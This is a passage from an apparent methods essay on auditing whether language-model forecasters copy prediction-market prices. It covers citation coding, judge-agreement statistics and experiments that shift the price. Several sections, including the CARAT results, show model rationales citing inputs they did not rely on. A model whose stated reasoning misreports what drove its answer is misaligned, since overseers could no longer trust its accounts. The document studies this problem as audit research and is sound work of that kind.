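This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a group that builds forecasting systems. The group has some interest in the conclusion, which suggests that research, which a forecasting system can supply, matters more than a bigger model. But the group discloses that it builds these systems, and it used public data and released its scripts.

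The human result is the weakest. Resampling the 56 questions gives a gap between humans and models of anywhere from 0.004 to 0.177 nats. Vaticinus also reports that superforecasters add about 75 times as much as models, but that ratio means little because the amount models add could easily be zero. Each superforecaster answered only about 28 questions, which is too few to hold out half and probably too few for the 1/(2N) correction to be accurate.

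The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the traders who set the price in the comparison. Vaticinus appears to use the freeze value, which has a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, against 0.087 for the superforecaster median. Dominus gives the due-date price a score of 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The traders had therefore closed most of the gap by the due date, presumably because they had read the news too. The superforecasters still scored better, by about 0.017.

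Most of the Institute's runs had no way to search, so the models' forecasts often lacked recent information that the price already reflected. Entries from outside teams, some of which could search the web, added an average of 0.0040 nats. This is consistent with the idea that research helps, but the advantage disappears without the single best round, and Vaticinus treats the idea only as a hypothesis.

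### A claim to beat the crowd

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a system that lets Gemini 3.1 Pro take up to ten steps on each question. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as a web search, and updates a written record of its probability and the evidence for and against. The system combines five separate runs, then corrects for each platform's tendency to produce forecasts that are too high or too low. On market questions, the prompt includes the price.

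The system scored 85.2 on 200 market questions from two autumn 2025 rounds, while the market price scored 81.5. These are Brier indexes without the adjustment for difficulty, so they are not comparable with the copier's 70.93. Murphy reported that the 3.7-point gain was significant at p < 0.001, and that none of four leading systems beat the price significantly. Cassi's system scored 0.6 points above the price, and GPT-5 scored 1.1 points below it.

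The p-value makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The test was one-sided, and only about 25 of the 200 questions resolved Yes, so a few unexpected outcomes could determine the result.

The system also had up to ten days more information than its baseline, the freeze value, because it could search for anything published before the due date. It could look up newer prices on Polymarket and Manifold, the source of 170 of the 200 questions, although Murphy found that this didn't help beyond ordinary search. The system beat the freeze value by about 0.012 in Brier score. The due-date price beats the freeze value by 0.0076 in Dominus's larger sample, so newer information could account for a good part of the system's lead. The extra days may have helped less here because these questions were easier.

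Another problem is that Murphy ran the system after the events had happened, using filters to hide later information. A check of one round found that 21 of the 1,375 search results the model saw (1.5%) contained later information the filters had missed. Even so few could have affected up to 21 of the round's 200 questions, and one leaked article can give away an answer.

| | Baseline | Market questions | Test | Result |
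|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominus | Due-date price | At least 50 per entry | Lower Brier score than the price | 442 of 527 entries worse, none better after correction |
| Vaticinus | Freeze value | About 40 to 250 per round, 25 rounds | Better predictions with price and forecast than with price alone | Models add 0.0012 nats |
| Murphy | Freeze value | 200, from two rounds | Lower Brier score than the price | One system better by 3.7 index points |

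The results conflict less than they seem to. Vaticinus averages over many models, most of which could not search, while Murphy tests one system built around search. Such a system could well add something to the price even if the average model adds nothing, but one test on 200 questions, against a ten-day-old price, does not establish that it does.

### Adding nothing without copying

A near-zero result does not prove that a model copied the price. In the July 2024 round, the Institute ran some models both with and without the price in the prompt. Vaticinus found that the models added 0.0028 nats with the price and 0.0008 without it. The models without the price had to make their own forecasts, and those forecasts contained almost no useful information that the market had missed.

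A forecaster that is as accurate as the market and never saw the price can get the same result. In the earlier example, the market and an independent model estimate the correct log-odds with unrelated errors. If both have a typical error of 0.5, the model adds about 0.009 nats. If both have a typical error of 0.2, it adds only about 0.0015, because the price leaves little to correct. The second figure is close to the Vaticinus average. An auditor would need roughly 2,600 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a contribution that small.

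If the model and the traders read the same articles and draw the same conclusions, the model's forecast adds nothing to the price, no matter how many questions the auditor collects. A forecaster that defers to the price for a good reason also adds nothing to it.

### Adding something without reading the evidence

A model can also add information by applying a fixed correction to the price. Suppose two platforms both show prices of 60%, but the events happen 60% of the time on the first and only 50% of the time on the second. The price-only equation doesn't include the platform, so it gives 55% for both. A model that subtracts ten points from every price on the second platform adds about 0.005 nats, four times the average that Vaticinus found, without reading any articles. This model is still copying, because its forecast would stay the same if the news changed and the price did not.

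Simpler corrections add nothing on this measure. If prices on every platform are too close to 50%, a larger b in the price-only equation can correct them. The Brier comparisons use the raw price, however, so a forecaster would get credit there for beating the market even if it only made this uniform correction.

Researchers have long documented one such bias in real prices, the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes happen even less often than their prices suggest. Murphy's system applies a correction for each platform, but it scored 84.8 without one, so the correction explains little of its lead over the price. The language model could still have made similar adjustments itself, for example by forecasting below the price because most questions of this kind resolve No.

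A newer price produces the same false impression. Suppose the freeze value is 60%, and a model looks up the current price of 72% and repeats it. Its forecast will add information to the freeze value, but all of that information comes from the traders.

An auditor can fix this by giving the baseline the same advantages, adding the due-date price, the platform and the time left until the deadline to the price-only equation, and then measuring what the forecast still adds. This takes many more questions than a single round provides. When Vaticinus tried to correct the July 2024 prices for bias before measuring added information, the corrected prices were so noisy that the models appeared to add 0.05 nats, about 40 times their average across all rounds.

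## Counting what the rationale cites

Besides comparing forecasts with prices and outcomes, an auditor can examine the rationales, which contain the model's own account of which inputs mattered. The auditor can count how often the rationales mention the market price and compare the counts between models. These counts measure only what the model wrote, and the forecast may have come from something else. If a model had the price in every prompt but mentions it in only 5% of its rationales, readers will likely conclude that its forecasts come from the news, even though it may have copied the price.

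### The coding scheme

The auditor takes a sample of forecasts and does the following:

1. List every input that each forecast had. If the model could search, the list has to come from the search log. The market price gets its own entry, and so do any betting odds or other forecasts quoted inside an article.
2. Mark which of these inputs the rationale mentions.
3. Record the role of each one. The price might be a starting point, a check on an estimate the model had already made, or a number it considered and rejected. News usually appears as an argument for or against. Some mentions will be unclear, and the scheme needs a code for those too.
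4. Record the order of the mentions and any weight the rationale gives them, such as "heavily" or "only slightly".
5. Divide the number of rationales that mention an input by the number of forecasts that had it. This is the input's citation rate. The same calculation works for each role, for example the share of forecasts that reject the price.

Suppose the central-bank rationale read: "Starting from the market's 60%, I see support for a cut in the low inflation reading and only a weak reason for doubt in the governor's call for patience." A coder would record:

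| Input | Mentioned | Role | Order | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | Yes | Starting point | 1 | None |
| Inflation reading | Yes | Argument for | 2 | None |
| Governor's speech | Yes | Argument against | 3 | Weak |
| Survey of economists | No | | | |
| Wage report | No | | | |

Real rationales are harder to code. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes a football match for which every model received the same ten sources and a market price of 74% for a Real Madrid win. Several of the sources were betting previews, so the market price was not the only ready-made probability in the prompt. Both models discussed here cited the market. GPT-4o forecast 70%, below the market price, and wrote that it had "adjusted the probabilities slightly" because of Madrid's lineup problems, which treats the market as a starting point. Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast 79%, above the market price, and wrote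 that it had "heavily weighed the consistent expert analysis, betting odds, and market data". This treats the market as an argument for Madrid, but the heavy weight applies to all three inputs together.

The search log matters because a model can't cite what it never found. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes BTF-2, a benchmark in which AI agents research 1,417 past questions using a fixed offline collection of web pages. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would approve a circular-economy bill by the end of 2025. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 gave this a 30% chance, and the bill passed. The agent's rationale never mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host and a strong reason for the government to want the bill passed. None of its 17 searches was about the summit or the climate. On a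 second run, the agent did find information about COP30 but discounted it and still forecast only 35%. Without the logs, an auditor couldn't tell whether an agent had missed the summit or had read about it and thought it unimportant.

### Who does the coding

The simplest method is to search the rationales for words such as "market", "price" or "Polymarket". Anyone can repeat the search and get the same result, but it misses some references to the market, such as "traders expect a cut", and counts some words that don't refer to it. On a question about whether Ethereum will reach $4,600, for example, "price" will usually mean the price of Ethereum. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rationale that cites a Polymarket page because the page showed that the market had already resolved No. A word search would count this as a use of the market's probability,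 although the agent had actually found the answer.

Human coders can recognise such cases and judge what role an input plays. They should not know which model wrote the rationale, what the outcome was or how close the forecast was to the price, since any of these could influence their codes. At least two people should code the same sample independently, because a category should not be coded automatically until humans can agree on how to apply it. But human coding takes a lot of work. When Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters look for serious reasoning errors, the experts reviewed only 130 of the 1,417 questions.

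A language model can act as a judge and code thousands of rationales. It needs the list of inputs and a definition of each role, and it should quote the words that support each code. A program can then check that those words appear in the rationale.

The auditor can also make the forecasting model list its sources. Li and colleagues do this in InfoDelphi, a system in which three agents forecast 375 Polymarket questions. Each document in the prompt has an identifier, and each agent must return a probability, a Yes or No label, a rationale and an "evidence_used" field that lists document identifiers. A program can count these identifiers without a judge and check that every listed document was in the prompt.

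The required format has the agent give its probability first and list its sources last. The list also accepts only document identifiers. In the second round, every agent sees the other agents' probabilities and their average, but an agent that copied the average could not report it in the list. A list meant to reveal copying therefore has to include an identifier for the market price.

### Checking a judge against people

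Suppose a human and a judge both code 200 rationales for whether they mention the price. They agree on 36 mentions and on 150 rationales without one. The judge finds 8 mentions that the human doesn't, and the human finds 6 that the judge doesn't. They agree 93% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Most rationales don't mention the price, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would agree with the human 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

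κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The human finds mentions in 21% of the rationales and the judge in 22%, so chance agreement is 0.21 × 0.22 + 0.79 × 0.78 = 0.66, and κ is 0.79. The judge that always answers "no mention" has a κ of 0.

If the human codes are right, the judge finds 36 of the 42 real mentions (86%) and wrongly reports one in 8 of the other 158 rationales (5%). The auditor can use these error rates to correct later counts:

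corrected rate = (reported rate − 0.05) / (0.86 − 0.05).

If the judge reports mentions in 10% of another model's rationales, the corrected rate is about 6%. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both models, so the human sample should include rationales from each. The sample should also include enough examples of each role, because false alarms can outnumber true cases when a role is rare. If 2% of rationales reject the price, a judge with these error rates would report that nearly 7% do.

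The judge in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each rationale from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well it uses its sources. Human raters scored 170 of the same rationales without seeing the model's name or the judge's scores. The human and machine scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and on every criterion more than 94% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. Agreement within a point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every rationale a 4 would pass whenever the human gave a 3, 4 or 5. The paper does not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would be zero for such a judge.

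A judge may also reward fluent writing. GPT-5's score for combining its evidence rose from 3.26 with minimal reasoning effort to 4.14 with high effort, but its Brier score, measured on a larger set of questions, hardly changed (0.188 and 0.184). The high-effort rationales may contain better reasoning that rarely affects the forecast, or they may just read better. An auditor can test whether style affects the scores by rewriting some rationales in plainer prose with the same citations and having them scored again. Fluent writing is less likely to sway a judge that only checks whether a rationale mentions the price than one that rates the rationale's quality.

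### Coding for reasoning habits

BTF-2 is also a large example of machine coding, though it covers habits of reasoning instead of inputs. Liptay and colleagues built a forecaster that was more accurate than any single agent they tested (a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for the Opus 4.6 agent). To find out what it did differently, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten habits by how prominent they were in each rationale. The habits come from a checklist the Good Judgment Project developed to train human forecasters. The table shows how often five of these habits ranked in the top three, as a percentage of rationales.

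| Habit | Most accurate forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong | 37.8 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Considering wildcards | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Comparing with similar past cases | 38.9 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 24.4 |
| Hunting for information | 38.0 | 94.3 | 84.4 | 97.4 |

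FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, reports that its best forecaster shows the first three habits "four to nine times more often" than the other agents. The percentages support this if one adds the three rows, which total 61 for the best forecaster and 7 to 15 for the others.

The ranking method probably exaggerates the difference. It counts the top three habits in each rationale, so the percentages for all ten habits must add up to 300. Hunting for information is in the top three for 94% of Opus's rationales but only 38% of the best forecaster's. The best forecaster's percentages for the other nine habits must therefore add up to 56 points more than Opus's, even if the best forecaster writes no more about those habits than Opus does.

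Human experts noticed that the best forecaster's rationales had a structure the others lacked, and that this made the comparison unrealistic for two habits, including hunting for information. Liptay and colleagues left both habits out of their main chart, but these had already affected the ranks of the other eight. The structure may also have favoured the first three habits, since FutureSearch describes these rationales as covering the strongest arguments on each side and the key uncertainties. An auditor counting citations can avoid both problems by marking each input as present or absent, without ranking, and by giving every model the same format.

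FutureSearch has published its questions, the best forecaster's rationales, and research summaries of about 12,000 characters each, so outsiders can try out a coding scheme on this data. The dataset has no column for a market price, so it is more useful for practising how to code citations of evidence than citations of a supplied probability.

Gemini read only the final rationales, which can leave out details in the full log. One BTF-2 question, written in October 2025, asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike by the end of that year. The Opus agent gave this 72%. Its rationale quoted the union president's warning that the next action "will be total and there will be no going back". He also said at the same press conference that the union would first meet to decide when to begin. The agent noted this condition during its research but left it out of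 its final analysis, and no new strike took place. A coder would correctly mark the warning as cited and the quotation as accurate, and would find the missing condition only by checking the log or the original article.

### Rationales that name the price

Evidence on how often rationales cite market prices is thin and consists mostly of single quotations. The best-known come from the Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, which ran an AI system on past meetings from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep it from knowing the outcomes. According to Good Judgment, the system's rationale a week before the September 2025 meeting cited two "outside view" anchors, Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities for each rate decision.

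In the coding scheme, these are two mentions of a signal as a starting point. A coder might mistakenly file both under base rates, because forecasters normally use "outside view" to mean the rate at which similar events happened in the past. A search for the word "price" would also miss them.

Good Judgment concludes that a system anchored to market trackers "will move when the market moves". The rationale alone can't show this, because the adjuster in the central-bank example would also name the market as its starting point. But the adjuster would change its forecast after important news even if the market had not yet reacted. The Financial Times system departed from the market at least once, before the September meeting. Good Judgment doesn't report how many of the system's rationales named a market, so its citation rate can't be compared with that of other forecasters. Dominus also mentions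 the test but relies on Good Judgment's summary, so it doesn't count as a second source.

Superforecasters cite the price too. According to Dominus, they had it for all 90 market questions in their set. One described moving towards a crowd that was more confident than they were. That rationale is easy to code because the forecaster had an opinion and used the price to revise it. The comment that a price of 36% "is about right" could fit more than one role, so it belongs under "unclear". Dominus quotes only these two rationales and doesn't report how often superforecasters cite the price. A fair comparison would code human and AI rationales for the same questions under the same scheme. Until someone does that, an auditor has no grounds for treating a mention of the price as more suspicious in a model than in a person.

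### Citing an input without using it

A rationale can accurately cite something in the prompt without depending on it. *CARAT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with questions about crystal structures. The model reads a text description of a crystal that includes a list of neighbouring atoms and a link pointing to that list. On one type of question, the model was right 72.1% of the time when its answer quoted the link and a related field, and 20.0% when it quoted neither. It never cited a link when the description didn't contain one. An auditor who checked the citations against the prompt would find them accurate and might well conclude that the model was following the link.

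But these descriptions contained only one suitable list, so the model could find it without the link. Wu and colleagues rebuilt the questions with four lists, each leading to a different answer, so that only the link identified the right one. They then pointed the link at a different list and changed nothing else. The model gave the same answer in 95.6% of 882 pairs, even though the correct answer had changed. It was right 32.3% of the time with the link and 26.8% without it. After training on such questions, it was right 99.8% of the time and kept the same answer in only 0.11% of pairs.

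The 95.6% figure is weak evidence of how often forecasting models ignore what they cite, because the task is so different. But it means that an auditor can't establish that a source influenced a forecast by confirming that the citations are accurate. The corresponding test for a forecaster is to change the cited price or article and see whether the forecast moves.

In one example from Li and colleagues, agents forecast whether buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to a sale of crypto tokens. One agent noted that the official dashboard showed $1.39 billion but still forecast 86%. In the next round, after seeing the other agents' forecasts of 12% and 3% and their reasons, it cited the same dashboard figure and forecast 11%. The dashboard counts as cited in both rounds, so a citation count would show no change in how the agent used it.

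Li and colleagues attribute the correction to the other agents' reasons. This is plausible, since their system forecast less accurately when agents exchanged only numbers. But the agent had also just seen two very low probabilities, and in the part of its rationale that Li and colleagues quote, it credits only the dashboard. We can't tell from the rationale alone how much of the 75-point drop came from the reasons and how much from the numbers.

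### From mentions to influence

To find out how often a model admits to using the price, an auditor first has to know which forecasts the price moved. This takes an experiment, such as rerunning each prompt with a different price. Suppose the auditor does this for 1,000 forecasts and gets the following result:

| | Mentions the price | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price moved the forecast | 120 | 280 | 400 |
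| Price did not move it | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The citation rate is 210 out of 1,000, or 21%. The disclosure rate, which counts only the forecasts that the price moved, is 120 out of 400, or 30%. Of the 210 mentions, 120 (57%) are in forecasts that the price moved. In the other 90, the model might have checked the price after reaching its own estimate, or added a sentence about the market because forecasters usually do.

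A mention of the price is still some evidence that it influenced the forecast. These rationales mention the price 30% of the time when it moved the forecast and 15% of the time when it didn't, so a mention doubles the odds that the price mattered, raising the probability from 40% to 57%. Omitting the price is much weaker evidence that it had no influence. The price moved 280 of the 790 forecasts whose rationales leave it out, so an auditor who called all 790 independent would be wrong on 35% of them.

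Without the experiment, the auditor has only the bottom row of the table. The 210 mentions could mean a disclosure rate of 100%, if the price moved exactly those 210 forecasts, or 0%, if it moved only forecasts among the other 790. Comparing citation rates can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the price moved only 100 of a second model's 1,000 forecasts, and the model mentions it in 90 of those and in 30 others. Its citation rate is 12%, lower than the first model's 21%, but its disclosure rate is 90%.

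Instructions to cite sources also change the counts. If the prompt requires every rationale to discuss the market price, all 1,000 will mention it. The citation rate and the disclosure rate both rise to 100%, but the price actually influenced only 40% of the forecasts that mention it, the same share as among all forecasts. The auditor then has to look at the role each rationale gives the price, such as "I started from the market's 60%" or "I ignored the market." An experiment can test either claim.

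Asking a model for a fuller account of its reasoning may also leave its forecasts largely unchanged. When *LLM-as-a-Prophet* added a prompt that made models set out their reasoning for the judge, the average Brier score changed by less than 0.02 for all 12 models and settings. The paper concludes that the prompt mainly produced a structured summary, though individual forecasts may still have changed. An auditor who adds a citation instruction should therefore run the same questions with and without it, and use the runs without it to measure the citation rate in ordinary use.

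## Changing or removing the price

An auditor who controls the prompt can change the price, run the question again and see whether the forecast changes too. If two prompts differ only in the price, any consistent difference between their forecasts comes from the price. Correlations and citation counts can't establish that the price caused the difference. The test requires access to the model, or help from the team that runs it, because an auditor can't rerun the question with only the published forecast.

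For the central-bank question, the auditor would keep the four articles and write these versions of the prompt:

| Version | Line about the number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| True price | A prediction market puts the chance at 60% | The ordinary forecast |
| No price | None | The model's own estimate |
| Shifted price | A prediction market puts the chance at 40% | How far the forecast follows the price |
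| Irrelevant number | A random-number generator produced 60 (in other runs, 40) | Whether any nearby number moves the forecast |

The irrelevant number has to carry no information about the outcome. Telling the forecaster to ignore the market's 60% is a different test, because the price is still informative and a sensible forecaster might use it anyway.

### The noise floor

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to run each version several times. The variation between identical runs is the *noise floor*, and an effect counts only if it is clearly larger.

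Forecasts can vary considerably between runs when the model searches the web. Murphy shows five runs of one agent forecasting whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, because different searches led the agent to different conclusions. At that level of variation, an auditor would need about 63 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Saving one set of search results and using it in every run removes much of the variation.

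Comparing the same questions with and without the price also matters. In Murphy's analysis of 12 versions of the system, differences between questions account for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between versions for under 3%. If the runs with the price included easier questions, the difference in difficulty could hide the effect of the price or be mistaken for it.

### The weight on the signal

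The *weight on the signal* is the change in the forecast divided by the change in the price, both in log-odds:

weight = (L(f₂) − L(f₁)) / (L(m₂) − L(m₁)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two prices, and f₁ and f₂ are the average forecasts they produce. Suppose the forecast rises from 45% to 55% when the auditor raises the price from 40% to 60%. In log-odds, the forecast moves by 0.401 and the price by 0.811, so the weight is about 0.49. A model that ignores the price has a weight of 0, and one that repeats it has a weight of 1.

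If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.063. The weight compares two such averages, so its standard error is 0.063 × √2 / 0.811, or 0.11. An estimate of 0.49 is therefore clearly above zero, but the true weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.71. Moving the price from 40% to 80% would cut the standard error to 0.05. Rounding can also hide the effect of very small price changes. A model that answers only in multiples of 5% may give the same forecast at 60% and 62% even if it relies heavily on the price.

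### Weight of advice and anchoring

Psychologists have long used a similar measure, the *weight of advice*. In their experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 50%, sees advice of 60% and finishes at 57% has a weight of advice of 0.7. People usually move less than halfway towards the advice.

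With a language model, the forecast made without the price can serve as the first estimate. But if that forecast is 59% and the price is 60%, the denominator is one percentage point, and a random one-point change in the final answer can move the weight from 0 to 1. Shifting the price avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the denominator. If the model sees its first estimate before revising, it may stick to that number.

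In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and asked them to revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by between 17% and 28%, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The average gave the human forecast a weight of one half on every question, while the models could vary the weight from question to question.

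Advice can also have a much larger effect. In Li and colleagues' token-sale example, the agent moved from 86% to 11%, and the other two forecasts averaged 7.5%. This gives a weight of advice of 0.96, though the other agents' reasons may account for part of the move.

Anchoring is the pull of an uninformative number on an estimate. In the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. By the log-odds formula, the wheel's number had a weight of 0.32.

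The random-number version of the central-bank prompt tests for the same thing. If the random number has a weight of 0.05 and the market price has a weight of 0.49, the model is mostly responding to the price because it is a market price. If both have a weight of 0.3, the forecast moves toward whatever percentage is in the prompt, and any reason in the rationale for trusting the market probably didn't affect the forecast.

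### ForecastBench with and without the price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own baseline models with and without the freeze value on the same questions. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs over 30 runs. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, and the median gain was 15.66 index points. The table gives the median scores and the equivalent Brier scores, calculated by inverting the leaderboard's formula.

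| | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Submitting the freeze value unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |

Without the price, the models were barely more accurate than answering 50% to every question. Adding the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they were still less accurate than the price itself. Karger and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Even with news and the crowd's forecast in the prompt, the best models only roughly matched the general public's median forecast.

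These scores allow a rough estimate of how far the models moved towards the price. Suppose a model starts from its own estimate and moves a fraction w of the way to the price, in percentage points. Suppose also that the price is well calibrated and the model's own estimate contains nothing useful that the price lacks, which is close to what the measurements of added information suggest. The model's remaining disadvantage against the price then shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)²:

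(1 − w)² = (0.102 − 0.085) / (0.235 − 0.085) ≈ 0.115.

This gives a w of about 0.66, so the models behaved as if they moved two-thirds of the way to the price. The figure is approximate because the copying score covers the whole question pool, while the other two scores are medians over runs. It also doesn't show how far individual forecasts moved, since a model that copied the price on 88% of the questions and ignored it on the other 12% would get almost the same score.

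*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* examines the July 2024 round in more detail. The Institute ran 46 configurations of 17 base models with and without the price in the prompt. In all 17 model families, adding the price brought forecasts closer to it, by a median of 7.7 percentage points, and improved the Brier score, by a median of 0.033. Nothing else in the prompts differed, so this is direct evidence that the price moved the forecasts.

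The Brier gain of 0.033 is about a quarter of the 0.13 implied by Dominus's medians and close to the 0.026 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained in Karger and colleagues' comparison. The models and questions differ, and Dominus doesn't give the gain for each model, so the reason for the gap with Dominus is unclear. An auditor shouldn't treat 15.66 points as the typical effect of a price.

A model that has no information to add to the price should move its forecast to the price. Near-zero added information therefore doesn't settle whether this movement was copying or correct updating, although Vaticinus argues that it does.

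### Giving the price to an agent that can search

The Institute's baseline models mostly had little recent evidence to weigh against the price. Murphy tested a system that can search the web, with and without the price, and the April 2026 version of the paper reports the results on an index based on absolute error. An index of 90 means forecasts were ten percentage points from the outcome on average, so these scores are not comparable with ForecastBench's.

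| 200 market questions | Without the price | With the price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 80.9 | 87.7 | 6.8 |
| Agent with search | 87.0 | 91.9 | 4.9 |
| Price submitted unchanged | | 90.6 | |

The paper's headline gain from the price is smaller, at 1.7 points, but it is averaged over 791 events, 591 of which come from dataset questions with no market price. On the market questions alone, the price helped nearly as much as web search, whose removal lowered the agent's score by 5.7 points. The agent's score on the dataset questions also differed by 0.6 points between the two runs, which gives some idea of how much scores can vary for reasons other than the price.

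The agent gained less from the price than the model alone did. Search may already have given it some of the traders' information, and it may also have had less room to improve. When the price was removed from the prompt, the agent could still look up price histories on Polymarket and Manifold. That may not have mattered much, since removing those lookups and other specialised tools left its score on market questions at 87.8.

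When given the price, the agent scored slightly better than the price alone, but this is hard to interpret because the index rewards forecasts that are too extreme. If an event has a 10% chance, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected index of 82, while a forecast of 0% has an expected index of 90. Most of these questions resolved No, so a system could improve its score just by pushing forecasts towards zero.

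The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. The model alone, with the price in its prompt, had a Brier score of 0.047, worse than the price's 0.034. The full agent scored 0.022, but only after a statistical correction to its forecasts. The paper's versions also differ on how much the corrected system improves on the price. In one version, it has a significant lead of 3.7 points on an index based on the Brier score. In another, the lead is 2.3 points, which is within the noise.

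### Telling the model to treat the price as a prior

A developer might try to prevent copying by instructing the model to treat the price as a prior, a starting probability to revise using the evidence. Murphy's system gives the model the price as an anchor for this purpose, but comparing prompts with and without the price tests the number and the instruction together. To test the instruction alone, an auditor would keep the price in every prompt and change only the instruction's wording.

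A 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, cited by Murphy, gives some reason for caution. It tested 38 prompt variants on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Most made little difference, and some, including instructions to use Bayesian reasoning, made the forecasts worse. This result concerns Bayesian prompts in general, so a well-written instruction about market prices might still help.

Such an instruction could easily make the forecast worse if it doesn't mention what the traders already know. Suppose the central-bank price is 60% and each of the four articles is 1.5 times more likely to appear if a cut is coming than if one isn't. A model that starts from 60% and updates on all four reaches 88%. But if the traders had already read the articles when they settled on 60%, the forecast should stay at 60%. The prompt should therefore give the date of the price and ask the model to update only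 on information that is newer than the price or that the traders have probably missed.

The weight the auditor should expect also depends on the wording. A model should give the price a weight near 1 if it follows an instruction to start from the price and update on new evidence, and near one half if it follows an instruction to average the price with its own estimate. If the measured weight is the same under both instructions, the wording has had little effect on how the model uses the price.

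### What a rational forecaster would do

Suppose the price is 60% and the forecaster reads an article that came out after the traders settled on it. The article is twice as likely to appear if the bank will cut rates as if it won't. A price of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. The article doubles them to 3 to 1, so the forecast should be 75%. In log-odds,

L(f) = L(m) + ln 2.

Now change the price to 40% and keep the article. The odds double from 0.67 to 1.33, and the forecast should be 57%.

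| | Price 40% | Price 60% | Weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier that repeats the price | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| Forecaster that adds the new article | 57% | 75% | 1 |
| Forecaster that ignores the price | same as at 60% | same as at 40% | 0 |

The forecaster that read the article adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds of both prices. This amount cancels when the auditor subtracts one forecast from the other, so the forecaster has a weight of exactly 1. A perfect copier has the same weight, so the weight can't show whether a forecaster copied the price or made perfect use of new evidence. The forecasts themselves do differ, because only the copier's match the price. But a model could also add 0.69 to every price whatever the article says. To find out where the gap comes from, the auditor has to change the article while holding the price fixed.

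A weight below 1 can be rational too. The calculation above assumes that the price already includes everything the forecaster knows except the article. Suppose instead that the market and the model each estimate the correct log-odds with unrelated errors, as in the earlier example where correct log-odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2. The best forecast then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more accurate one:

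weight = (1/n²) / (1/n² + 1/k² + 1/s²),

where n is the market's typical error, k is the model's and s is 2. With a market error of 0.5, the best weights are:

| Model's typical error (log-odds) | Best weight on the price |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 |

A model about as accurate as the market should give the price a weight near one half, like the 0.49 in the earlier example. A model with little information of its own should come close to repeating the price. The Institute's models without search had little information, so moving roughly two-thirds of the way to the price may have been too small a change. A high weight on the price is suspicious only if there was good reason to rely more on the model's own estimate.

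By the formula, a model with a typical error of 1 should lower its weight on the price from 0.76 to 0.17 if the market is thinly traded and has a typical error of 2. An auditor can test this by running the shifted prices twice, once with a note that the market has thousands of traders and once with a note that it has three. If the weight falls sharply in the second version, the model takes the quality of the price into account. If the weight stays the same, the model probably isn't deferring to the market because it is heavily traded, even if its rationale says so. This test separates the deferrer in the central-bank example from the copier, but the adjuster might also keep the same weight, because it starts from any price it sees.

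### Prices the model doesn't believe

A shifted price may be implausible. If the prompt gives the chance of a cut as 5% and an article reports that traders expect one, the model may reasonably treat the price as a mistake. It may also treat the prompt as a test. Suppose the model forecasts 45% at a price of 40% and 55% at 60%, but 44% at a price of 5% and 56% at 95%. Its weight on the price is 0.49 over the narrow range and 0.08 over the wide one. An auditor who tried only the extreme prices would conclude that the model hardly uses the market.

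Testing several prices shows where the model starts to give the price less weight. A model that discounts a strange price has probably compared it with something else it knows. A pure copier would return 5% when given 5% and 95% when given 95%. However, a model that discounts these prices might instead distrust all extreme prices, whatever the articles contain. The auditor can check this on questions where a price of 5% is reasonable.

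Recent market history is a good source of believable prices. If the central-bank contract traded between 48% and 66% over the past month, those two prices differ by 0.74 in log-odds, almost as much as 40% and 60%. The auditor also has to check the prompt for other copies of the price. An article that quotes the true 60% will contradict a shifted price of 48%, and the model may use the quoted figure instead. The measured weight would then be low even if the model was copying from the article.

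### Prices that change how the model reads the articles

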